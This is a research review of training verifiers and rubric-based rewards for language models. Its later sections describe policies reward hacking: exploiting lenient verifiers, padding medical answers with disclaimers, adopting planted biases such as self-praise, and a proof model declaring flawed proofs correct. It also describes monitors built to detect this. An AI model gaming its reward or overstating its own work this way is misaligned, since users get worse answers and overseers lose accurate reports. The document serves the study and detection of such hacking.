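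Li and colleagues' best model, trained without physicians' rubrics, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2. A model can evidently learn much of what physicians reward from rubrics written by models. But the same model scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5, so its HealthBench result does not show that it matches GPT-5 overall.

A fair comparison would train a separate copy of the same policy on each kind of rubric, then have physicians who didn't write the rubrics choose between the responses without knowing which copy produced them. Grading with HealthBench's own criteria could favour the copy trained on physicians' rubrics, because its training rewards would closely resemble the test.

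### Experts as editors

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve generated rubrics. They work for Handshake AI, a data vendor that may benefit if developers follow this advice, but the results in *RubricBench* support the recommendation. They also say editing brings "enormous time-savings" over writing from scratch, but they did not measure the time.

Other projects give similarly thin evidence. *PPT-Eval* reports that model-written drafts of the criteria and the scoring code greatly sped up the work, but it doesn't give an estimate of how long the work would have taken without them. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of software that helps people write and revise rubrics, one participant said the software saved a lot of time. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at once.

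Reviewing long drafts could use up much of the time experts save by having a model write them. Rubricon's rubrics for *PRBench* average about 39 criteria, compared with about 17 in the experts' rubrics for the same tasks. If an expert spent 30 seconds checking each criterion, reviewing an average Rubricon rubric would take more than 19 minutes, longer than the clinicians needed to write and test one of their much shorter rubrics.

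Starting from a model's draft can also influence what an expert notices. An expert who received the model's rubric for the SQL request might correct the list of libraries without noticing that the task was impossible. Experts could reduce that risk by writing down the few most important criteria before opening the draft. This could also use their time efficiently, since two human criteria per prompt helped Gemini 3 Flash far more than a complete rubric it wrote itself. Chen and colleagues describe another option, a system that draws out people's preferences in conversation and turns them into criteria.

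## How are verifiers trained to apply rubrics?

Most of the projects described so far used a prompted verifier. Developers can instead train one on examples of correct verdicts, as researchers did for school mathematics in 2021.

### From correct answers to written criteria

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to judge whether a solution to an arithmetic problem was correct. The labels were easy to produce because the problems had known answers. Another model then wrote many solutions to each new problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This method improved results significantly and benefited more from extra training data than ordinary fine-tuning did.

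A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, so it can show where the reasoning went wrong, even when two mistakes cancel out and give the right number. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, a dataset in which human experts had labelled every step. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with showing that checking steps separately improves mathematical reasoning.

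Expert labels of this kind are slow and expensive to produce, so later projects estimated them, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 7 of 8 succeed, the step gets 0.875. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that verifiers that score steps typically failed on problems harder than those in the standard datasets, and that they did worse than general models prompted to criticize a solution step by step.

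These verifiers learned to judge only correctness, and they learned it from labels rather than a rubric. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023) trained an evaluator that takes a rubric as input, along with an instruction, a response and a reference answer. The rubric describes what each score from 1 to 5 means for one quality, such as suitability for children. The evaluator writes feedback and then gives a score. For the training data, the researchers wrote 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and generated 100,000 responses with feedback, divided equally among the five scores.

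A 13-billion-parameter model trained to imitate this feedback gave scores that correlated at 0.897 with human scores on 45 rubrics, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 itself. The test may have been fairly easy, since GPT-4 wrote some of the test responses to deserve particular scores, as it had for the training data. The follow-up, *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), can also choose between two responses.

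### The general recipe

Training a verifier for rubrics usually takes four steps:

1. Developers collect responses to many prompts, each with its rubric.
2. People or a stronger model judge every response on every criterion, often with a short reason.
3. The verifier learns from these labels by imitation, reinforcement learning or both.
4. Developers test it on new prompts and, ideally, on responses from a newer policy.

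In imitation learning, the verifier learns to reproduce the labeller's reasons and verdicts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasons and receives a reward when its verdicts match the labels. The second method is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), since a program can check whether a yes-or-no verdict matches the label.

An expert grading the reply "This is most likely heartburn, but call an ambulance now to be safe" on the four chest-pain criteria would answer yes, no, no, yes. A verifier that missed the heartburn diagnosis and answered yes, no, no, no would match the expert on three of the four and score 0.75.

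A verifier can also earn a high reward while ignoring its input. If 90% of the labels are "yes", a verifier that always answers "yes" earns an average reward of 0.9 but gets every "no" label wrong. Developers therefore need to either balance the labels, as in *Prometheus*, or measure accuracy on the "no" labels separately.

The newer policy matters in the last step because training changes how the policy writes. *VeriGate* (2026) lists the resulting mismatch between the verifier's training data and the responses it later judges among the main weaknesses of learned step verifiers.

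### AdvancedIF: a verifier for detailed instructions

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, followed this method at Meta for prompts with many instructions. In one example, the user asked for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by walking time, under headings that were bold, italic and underlined. An expert turned the request into seven yes-or-no criteria. A labeller then judged a response on each one and gave a reason. The headings failed, for instance, because they were bold but not italic or underlined.

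The verifier started as Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open models. It was first trained to imitate human evaluations for about 5,000 prompts, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000. The table shows how often it agreed with human verdicts on held-out examples.

| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
| After imitation | 0.656 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
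| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

Training improved Maverick a great deal, but only to the level of o3-mini, a reasoning model that needed no labels. The held-out examples came from the same collection as the training data, so they don't show how well the verifier judged a policy that had been adapting to it.

The policy was a second copy of Maverick. A third copy, trained on thousands of expert-written rubrics, wrote the rubrics for the policy's training prompts. The researchers tested the policy on their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics, where a response passes only if it meets every criterion. The policy's score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. With about 7.6 criteria per conversation, if the policy met each criterion independently, its success rate on a single criterion would have risen only from about 92% to 93%. It also gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a test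 of long conversations, but only 0.1 on IFEval, where code checks whether responses follow the instructions.

These gains come from the whole pipeline, and the evidence for the verifier's own contribution is only qualitative. He et al. report that policies learned to exploit the prompted Maverick judge and that the trained verifier was more robust, but they give no scores for policies trained with each verifier. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that stop mid-sentence.

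The choice of reward made a large difference. A reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise led to the 58.1%, while a reward equal to the share of criteria met led to 53.6%. The test gives no partial credit, which favours the stricter reward, so this result is weaker evidence against partial credit than it seems. The share-based reward did better on multi-turn conversations (64.4% against 56.4%) but much worse on complex single requests (49.8% against 66.4%), which makes the averages hard to interpret. The paper lists an average of 55.7% for an even mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores beside it average 52.8%.

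### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and even a correct result can rest on a faulty argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, without a reference solution. The verifier scores every proof on the same rubric: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a serious gap.

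The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, though the paper doesn't give the number. The verifier writes a critique followed by a score. If it uses the required format, its reward is

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. Suppose a proof divides by zero in its fourth line and the expert gave it 0. A verifier that also gave it 0 but cited a nonexistent mistake in the second line would receive the full reward.

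To close this gap, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of critiques. It checks whether the faults a critique identifies exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised average critique quality from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. However, the same meta-verifier measured critique quality, so part of the gain may come from critiques that exploit its errors.

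The policy here is a proof-writing model. It has to grade its own proof as well, because the researchers noticed that it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. Its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × (quality of its self-critique).

Assuming that an honest self-critique gets full marks for quality, the possible outcomes include:

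| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't solve a problem therefore gets a higher reward for saying so, and a still higher one for finding and fixing the faults in its work before it finishes.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that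 its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

Repeating the analysis helps catch mistakes that the verifier finds only some of the time. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a mistake, 16 independent ones will all miss it only 3% of the time. But if the verifier never catches a mistake, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next version of the verifier learns to accept the mistake.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded these proofs. The results also depended on extensive search, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. It is therefore unclear from the contest scores how much of the success came from training against the verifier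 and how much from using it to choose among proofs afterwards.

### Training the rubric writer as well

In AdvancedIF, the rubric writer and the verifier were trained separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system that trains them for a common goal using only preference labels. Both are 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two responses. Both are rewarded when the choice matches the human label.

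The researchers train the judge while holding the writer fixed, then train the writer while holding the judge fixed, because changing both models at once would give each a moving target. The judge goes first because its updates are less noisy. With a fixed rubric, the noise comes only from the judge's uncertain choice, while the writer's updates also vary with the rubric it produces. Training the writer first lowered average accuracy on preference benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%.

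One test prompt is a question about whether a thumb war is violent. Two other judge models gave too much weight to the word "war", and one of them chose a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's rubric included a hard requirement that the response address thumb wars, which ruled that response out.

Rubric-ARM scored 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for the separately trained rubric writer and judge from OpenRubrics and 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3 doing both jobs. But the OpenRubrics pair learned only by imitation, so the 4.7-point gain may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than the joint goal. When used as a reward for GRPO, Rubric-ARM raised a small Qwen policy's average score on instruction-following and preference tests from 46.8 to 55.4. A judge trained to reason without a separate rubric writer raised it to 52.3.

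As with OpenRubrics, a rubric can be rewarded for a bad reason, such as favouring longer responses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also lists EvoRubrics, which trains the rubric writer together with the policy.

### Learning from a coding agent's history

The best evidence that a coding agent has succeeded in real use is often whether people keep its code, but this evidence is scarce. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* covers about 152,000 pieces of work by the agent OpenHands, each running from a user's request to the agent's message that it had finished. Only 4% of them had a record of how much of the code survived.

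The researchers filled the gap with a fixed rubric of 24 features, such as skipping tests, misunderstanding the user or being asked to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 labelled every piece of work without seeing its outcome. A 4-billion-parameter critic then learned to predict the features and, where a record existed, whether the code survived.

The test of the critic used 148 programming tasks, each with eight attempts, of which some had succeeded and some had failed. Choosing an attempt at random solved 57.9% of the tasks. Choosing with a critic trained only on outcomes solved 63.6%, and choosing with one trained on outcomes and the rubric solved 73.8%. When choosing among four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the outcome-only critic did worse than chance, though it helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rubric-trained critic helped with both models.

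The method is sensitive to its settings. When the researchers trained the critic to predict the exact share of surviving code, instead of whether all of it survived, the rubric-trained version fell to 45.6%. The critic is less clearly useful for training than for choosing attempts. A coding model fine-tuned on work the critic rated highly solved 47.8% of a 500-task benchmark, up from 46.6%, a gain of six tasks.

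### Reading the code before writing the rubric

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, focus on writing the criteria and use a prompted model as the judge. An agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores a code repository and writes a weighted checklist for fixing a particular bug. GPT-5 then grades proposed fixes against the checklist without running any code.

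A model writes more specific criteria after exploring the repository. Given only the bug report, the model wrote a criterion requiring the fix to target the code that handles relational operators. After reading the repository, it wrote one that specified the method to add and the class it belonged in. A judge can check the second criterion much more easily. When GPT-5 graded a sample of Sonnet's criteria five times each, 98% got the same verdict every time.

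The researchers used the checklists to pick one of 16 fixes written by a smaller Qwen model for each of 500 bugs:

| Method of choosing | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's direct rating of each fix | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 65.6% |

Without access to the repository, the checklists did 1.4 points worse on these fixes and 4.0 points worse on another model's fixes. Criteria can also be too specific. Among fixes that passed the real tests but scored low on the checklist, GPT-5 classified 46% of the failed criteria as unhelpful, often because they required one particular solution.

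Raghavendra and colleagues compared training a classifier with training a rubric writer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B either to classify bug fixes as right or wrong, using 4,696 labelled examples, or to write rubrics, using 2,000 recorded sessions of Sonnet writing them. The rubric writer led to substantially better choices of fix, but it had the advantage of being able to read the repository, while the classifier saw only the bug report and the fix. The researchers haven't yet used the rubrics as a training reward.

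### Kimi K2: practising on checkable tasks

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that judges its own responses. A critic version of Kimi K2 compares the responses in pairs, guided by general rubrics about the assistant's values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of prompts. The critic learned the basics of judging from preference data.

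During reinforcement learning, developers keep updating the critic on the policy's latest responses to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the critic favoured the right response. They hope that better judgment on these tasks carries over to creative writing, where no program can check. This is plausible for skills such as spotting a contradiction, but it's hard to see how training on mathematics would teach a critic which of two poems is better. The developers report no comparison with a critic that stayed fixed.

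### What a trained verifier costs

Training a verifier moves human effort from writing criteria to labelling judgments. If each of the roughly 19,000 prompts behind the AdvancedIF verifier had one labelled response, and each took 4.73 minutes to label, as it did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench, the labelling would take about 1,500 hours. In that time, the clinicians who evaluated Hyperscribe could have written about 5,000 rubrics at 17.7 minutes each. The comparison is rough because checking the format of a list of hikes is quicker than grading a legal memo, although Meta's labellers for AdvancedIF also had to write down their reasons.

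The two investments also last differently. A clinician's rubric covers one case, while a trained verifier can apply any number of new rubrics of a familiar kind. But most of these systems still need someone or something to supply the rubrics:

| Work | Source of the labels | Where it still needs a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Experts' verdicts on each criterion | A new one for every prompt, written by a trained model |
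| Shao and colleagues | Experts' scores for proofs and critiques, later automatic labels | One fixed scale for all proofs |
| Xu and colleagues | Human preferences | A new one for every prompt, written by the system |
| *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* | o3's labels and surviving code | During training only |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Sonnet's sessions, if a smaller model writes the rubrics | A new one for every bug |
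| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Preferences, then checkable results | General rubrics, plus human-written ones for some prompts |

Once trained, a small verifier runs quickly. The coding critic produces its 24 judgments in about 1.1 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for o3, and Rubric-ARM's two models take 33.5 seconds to write rubrics for 100 prompts and judge the responses. A written rubric can also help a small prompted judge, so a developer who wants low running costs doesn't always have to collect labels.

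A trained verifier is harder to inspect. If labellers had often accepted "see your doctor today" as a call for emergency help, the verifier would learn to accept it too, and nobody could discover this by reading the criterion. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that learned step verifiers bring back the opacity that RLVR had removed. Written reasons help only if they are the verifier's real reasons, and DeepSeek's verifier could get full reward while inventing faults until the meta-verifier checked them. The coding critic gives only numbers, without written reasons. Developers can still test a trained verifier on deliberately damaged responses, as they would test a rubric.

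Trained verifiers also go out of date. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks predicted which real-world code would survive no better than chance, and its choices on the 148 programming tasks were worse than chance. Prompted verifiers can also fail on unfamiliar responses, but developers can fix them by rewriting the instructions or switching to a newer model, while a trained verifier needs new labels for the current policy's responses. DeepSeek eventually produced these labels automatically, and Kimi K2's developers take them from checkable tasks, but a verifier for medical advice would probably need clinicians to label new responses each time the policy changed substantially.

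## What does a model learn when it is trained against a rubric?

If a policy's average score on the chest-pain rubric rises from 3 points to 8 during training, the policy may have learned to recognize an emergency and say so plainly, as the rubric's author intended. It may instead have learned that the verifier counts "seek prompt medical attention" as advice to call emergency services. Or it may now write a 2,000-word essay that meets every positive criterion but doesn't mention calling an ambulance until near the end, because no criterion covers length or order.

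All of these raise the reward, and one policy can learn all of them at once. Regrading its responses helps tell them apart. If a more accurate verifier applies the same rubric and gives much less credit, the policy has been exploiting the training verifier's errors. If accurate verifiers confirm the credit but judges who haven't seen the rubric think the responses have become worse, the rubric probably leaves out something important.

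### Regrading with stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran both checks in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each domain, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the responses but had no influence on training.

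The researchers chose the two verifiers after comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's responses to 1,000 prompts per domain. "Wrong credits" in the table is the share of all verdicts in which the candidate passed a criterion that the panel failed.

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrong credits, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credits, science |
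|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weaker verifiers err mostly by being too lenient. This is the more dangerous kind of error in training, because it rewards the policy for responses that don't meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini is also the verifier that Gunjal and colleagues used for their main results.

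The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. On about 3,200 expert verdicts per domain, the researchers measured each model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for passes and for fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel members matched the human experts about as well as the strong verifier did, so either could be wrong when the panel and the strong verifier disagree. When the panel and GPT-4o-mini disagree, GPT-4o-mini is more likely to be wrong.

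### How often new credit was undeserved

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. They looked at the criteria that the training verifier now passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint, and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly passed criteria).

If newly passed criteria are worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 80 of those points, the rate is 40%. This measure is cautious because a criterion counts as rejected only if all three judges reject it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score.

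With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the weak-verifier medical run with larger policies, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

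Much of the starting 39% is probably ordinary grading error. Before training, the model met fewer than a third of the medical criteria, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of them, so roughly a third of the credit it gave was undeserved. The 26-point rise is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the verifier.

Even so, the policy trained with the weak verifier also improved by the panel's standards. Its medical score from the panel rose from 24.6% to about 38% and then slipped to 36.0%, while the training verifier's score kept rising. HealthBench scores followed a similar course:

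| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Training against the weak verifier past step 200 undid about a fifth of the policy's HealthBench gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its figures work out to 19%.) The policy trained against the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

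### What the verifiers got wrong

GPT-5.4 read the verifier's explanation and the panel's objections for each of 53,447 undeserved credits, then described in one sentence why the verifier had given credit wrongly. The researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks the user to call an ambulance and keep the father at rest. The reply mentions only the ambulance. |
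| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for an explanation that arm pain can signal a heart attack. The reply urges an ambulance without saying why. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a call to emergency services. The reply says to see a doctor today. |

In one real case, a criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation, but the verifier passed a response that only gave several examples.

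GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often rather than finding new ones. In the largest subgroup, 32.9% of the errors, the criterion required two things and the verifier accepted a response with only one, even though the grading instructions said to fail a criterion if any part was missing.

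### When the rubric is satisfied and the answer is worse

The second check used the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models compared its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

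| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell less after training with the strong verifier than with the weak one, but it still fell. With GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the rating in medicine dropped by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

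The instructions to the judges without a rubric weren't neutral. They told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, which is close to how the trained model's responses differed from the original's. The scale for factual correctness also used the number of false claims rather than their share, and five or more earned the lowest rating, so a response three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating.

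Further analysis suggests that this happened. Among the trained model's responses to a given prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). A patient is still worse off with six false statements than with two. Rezaei and colleagues audited a policy trained against GPT-4o-mini and found that the share of false claims also rose.

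The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, a majority of the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of those prompts, compared with 82% in the main test. This may be because responses grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times in the main test. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest instead that effects are smaller on HealthBench because its rubrics have more absence criteria. That explanation is less likely, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and these judges never saw them.

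Independent evidence supports this in medicine but not in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports blind comparisons by two model judges, made without a rubric. The judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, but both preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a result from a single model judge can be close to meaningless.

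### More to include than to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rubrics' balance between presence and absence criteria. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. In these rubrics, a response earns points for meeting an absence criterion, for example by containing no incorrect statements. The table shows how well the policy trained with the strong verifier met each kind of criterion before and after training.

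| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

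Nearly half of the total gain came from stating specific facts, which is roughly what the rubric writers wanted. But disclaimers supplied about a fifth of the gain, although they held only 8.4% of the weight. Advice to consult a healthcare provider fits almost any medical answer, so a policy can earn these points without any more knowledge of the patient's problem.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer about chest pain should contain, but not every way an answer could be padded, misleading or slightly false.

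This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on absence criteria, so they can't say how much of the decline the imbalance caused. A verifier that favours long answers could produce some of the same pattern. The researchers also ran each setting only once, and a model made every reference judgment in the comparison.

### A warning signal from the policy itself

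Regrading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the rubrics and the policy's own probabilities. It measures how closely the policy, given only the prompt, has come to resemble the same policy when it is also given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds every token of those responses, with the rubric and without it:

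gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

The gap is normally negative, because a response written with the rubric is less likely without it. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is ln(0.4) − ln(0.5), or −0.22. A gap of zero would mean the policy no longer needs the rubric to write that way.

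In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign of when to stop the runs with the weak verifier. In the weak-verifier medical runs, the gap was closest to zero exactly at the panel's best step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping there would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below if training had stopped at the training verifier's highest score.

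The rubric-guided responses remained good, which matters because the signal would be useless if they were getting worse. Before any training, the model scored 75% on medical prompts when it could read the rubric, about twice what any weak-verifier checkpoint scored without it.

However, the gap doesn't show whether the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without a rubric rated the resulting policy's responses below the original policy's. The policy was becoming more like a model that follows the rubric closely, including whatever the rubric gets wrong.

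### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

In ordinary training, a judge's biases are unknown and mixed together, so it's hard to say which one a policy exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the response against the rubric, and the other checks for a single irrelevant feature:

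reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The four features were particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm or reassuring tone, and praise for the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on both an instruction-following dataset and HealthBench, for eight runs in total. They defined the start of hacking as the first step where the bonus had pushed the reward clearly above the rubric score and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses.

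Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, but at very different times. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
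| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Tone | – | None |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Three-part format | – | None |

Within each task, features with lower odds ratios took longer to become common. A feature that appears mainly in poor responses has to overcome their low rubric scores before GRPO reinforces it. The pattern is suggestive, since with three runs per task, the probability of seeing this order in both tasks by chance is 1 in 36. A feature's frequency in the untrained model's responses probably matters too, because training can't reinforce something the policy never produces. Wang and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no hacking because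 the features were rare.

Once hacking had begun, it spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When told directly to use the three-part format, Qwen3-4B did so 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. The format also spread far more slowly than the other features, and its share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

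The hacking also damaged the skill that the rubric was meant to teach. On a separate instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7, a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the three policies trained with planted biases scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. But some of the hacked policies did about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares responses, so a developer who looked only at that test could miss the damage.

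The researchers also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, without access to the separate bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it dated the slow-spreading format 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors, which judged sampled steps one at a time, each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Since every test run contained hacking, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

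CHERRL's biases are cruder than those of a real judge, which gives no fixed bonus for self-praise and may favour it only slightly or only in some contexts. The experiments also used a single small policy, so the step numbers won't apply to other models.

### Gains on tests with answer keys

Improvement on a test that uses neither a rubric nor a judge is the clearest sign that a policy has learned something real. Bhattarai and colleagues, whose policy gained 8 points on GPQA-Diamond, also report a rise from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a larger set of science questions from the same benchmark. They suggest that rubrics about scientific documents teach habits such as precision and step-by-step justification rather than facts. But the model initially scored about as well as guessing, so some of the gain could come from learning to handle the question format.

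Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training on science prompts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 41.1 to 44.7. Rubric training on medical prompts lowered its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, from 65.2 to 62.6. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.9 points on GPQA and stayed level on MedQA. The instruction-following policy from He and colleagues barely improved on IFEval, which uses code to check responses.

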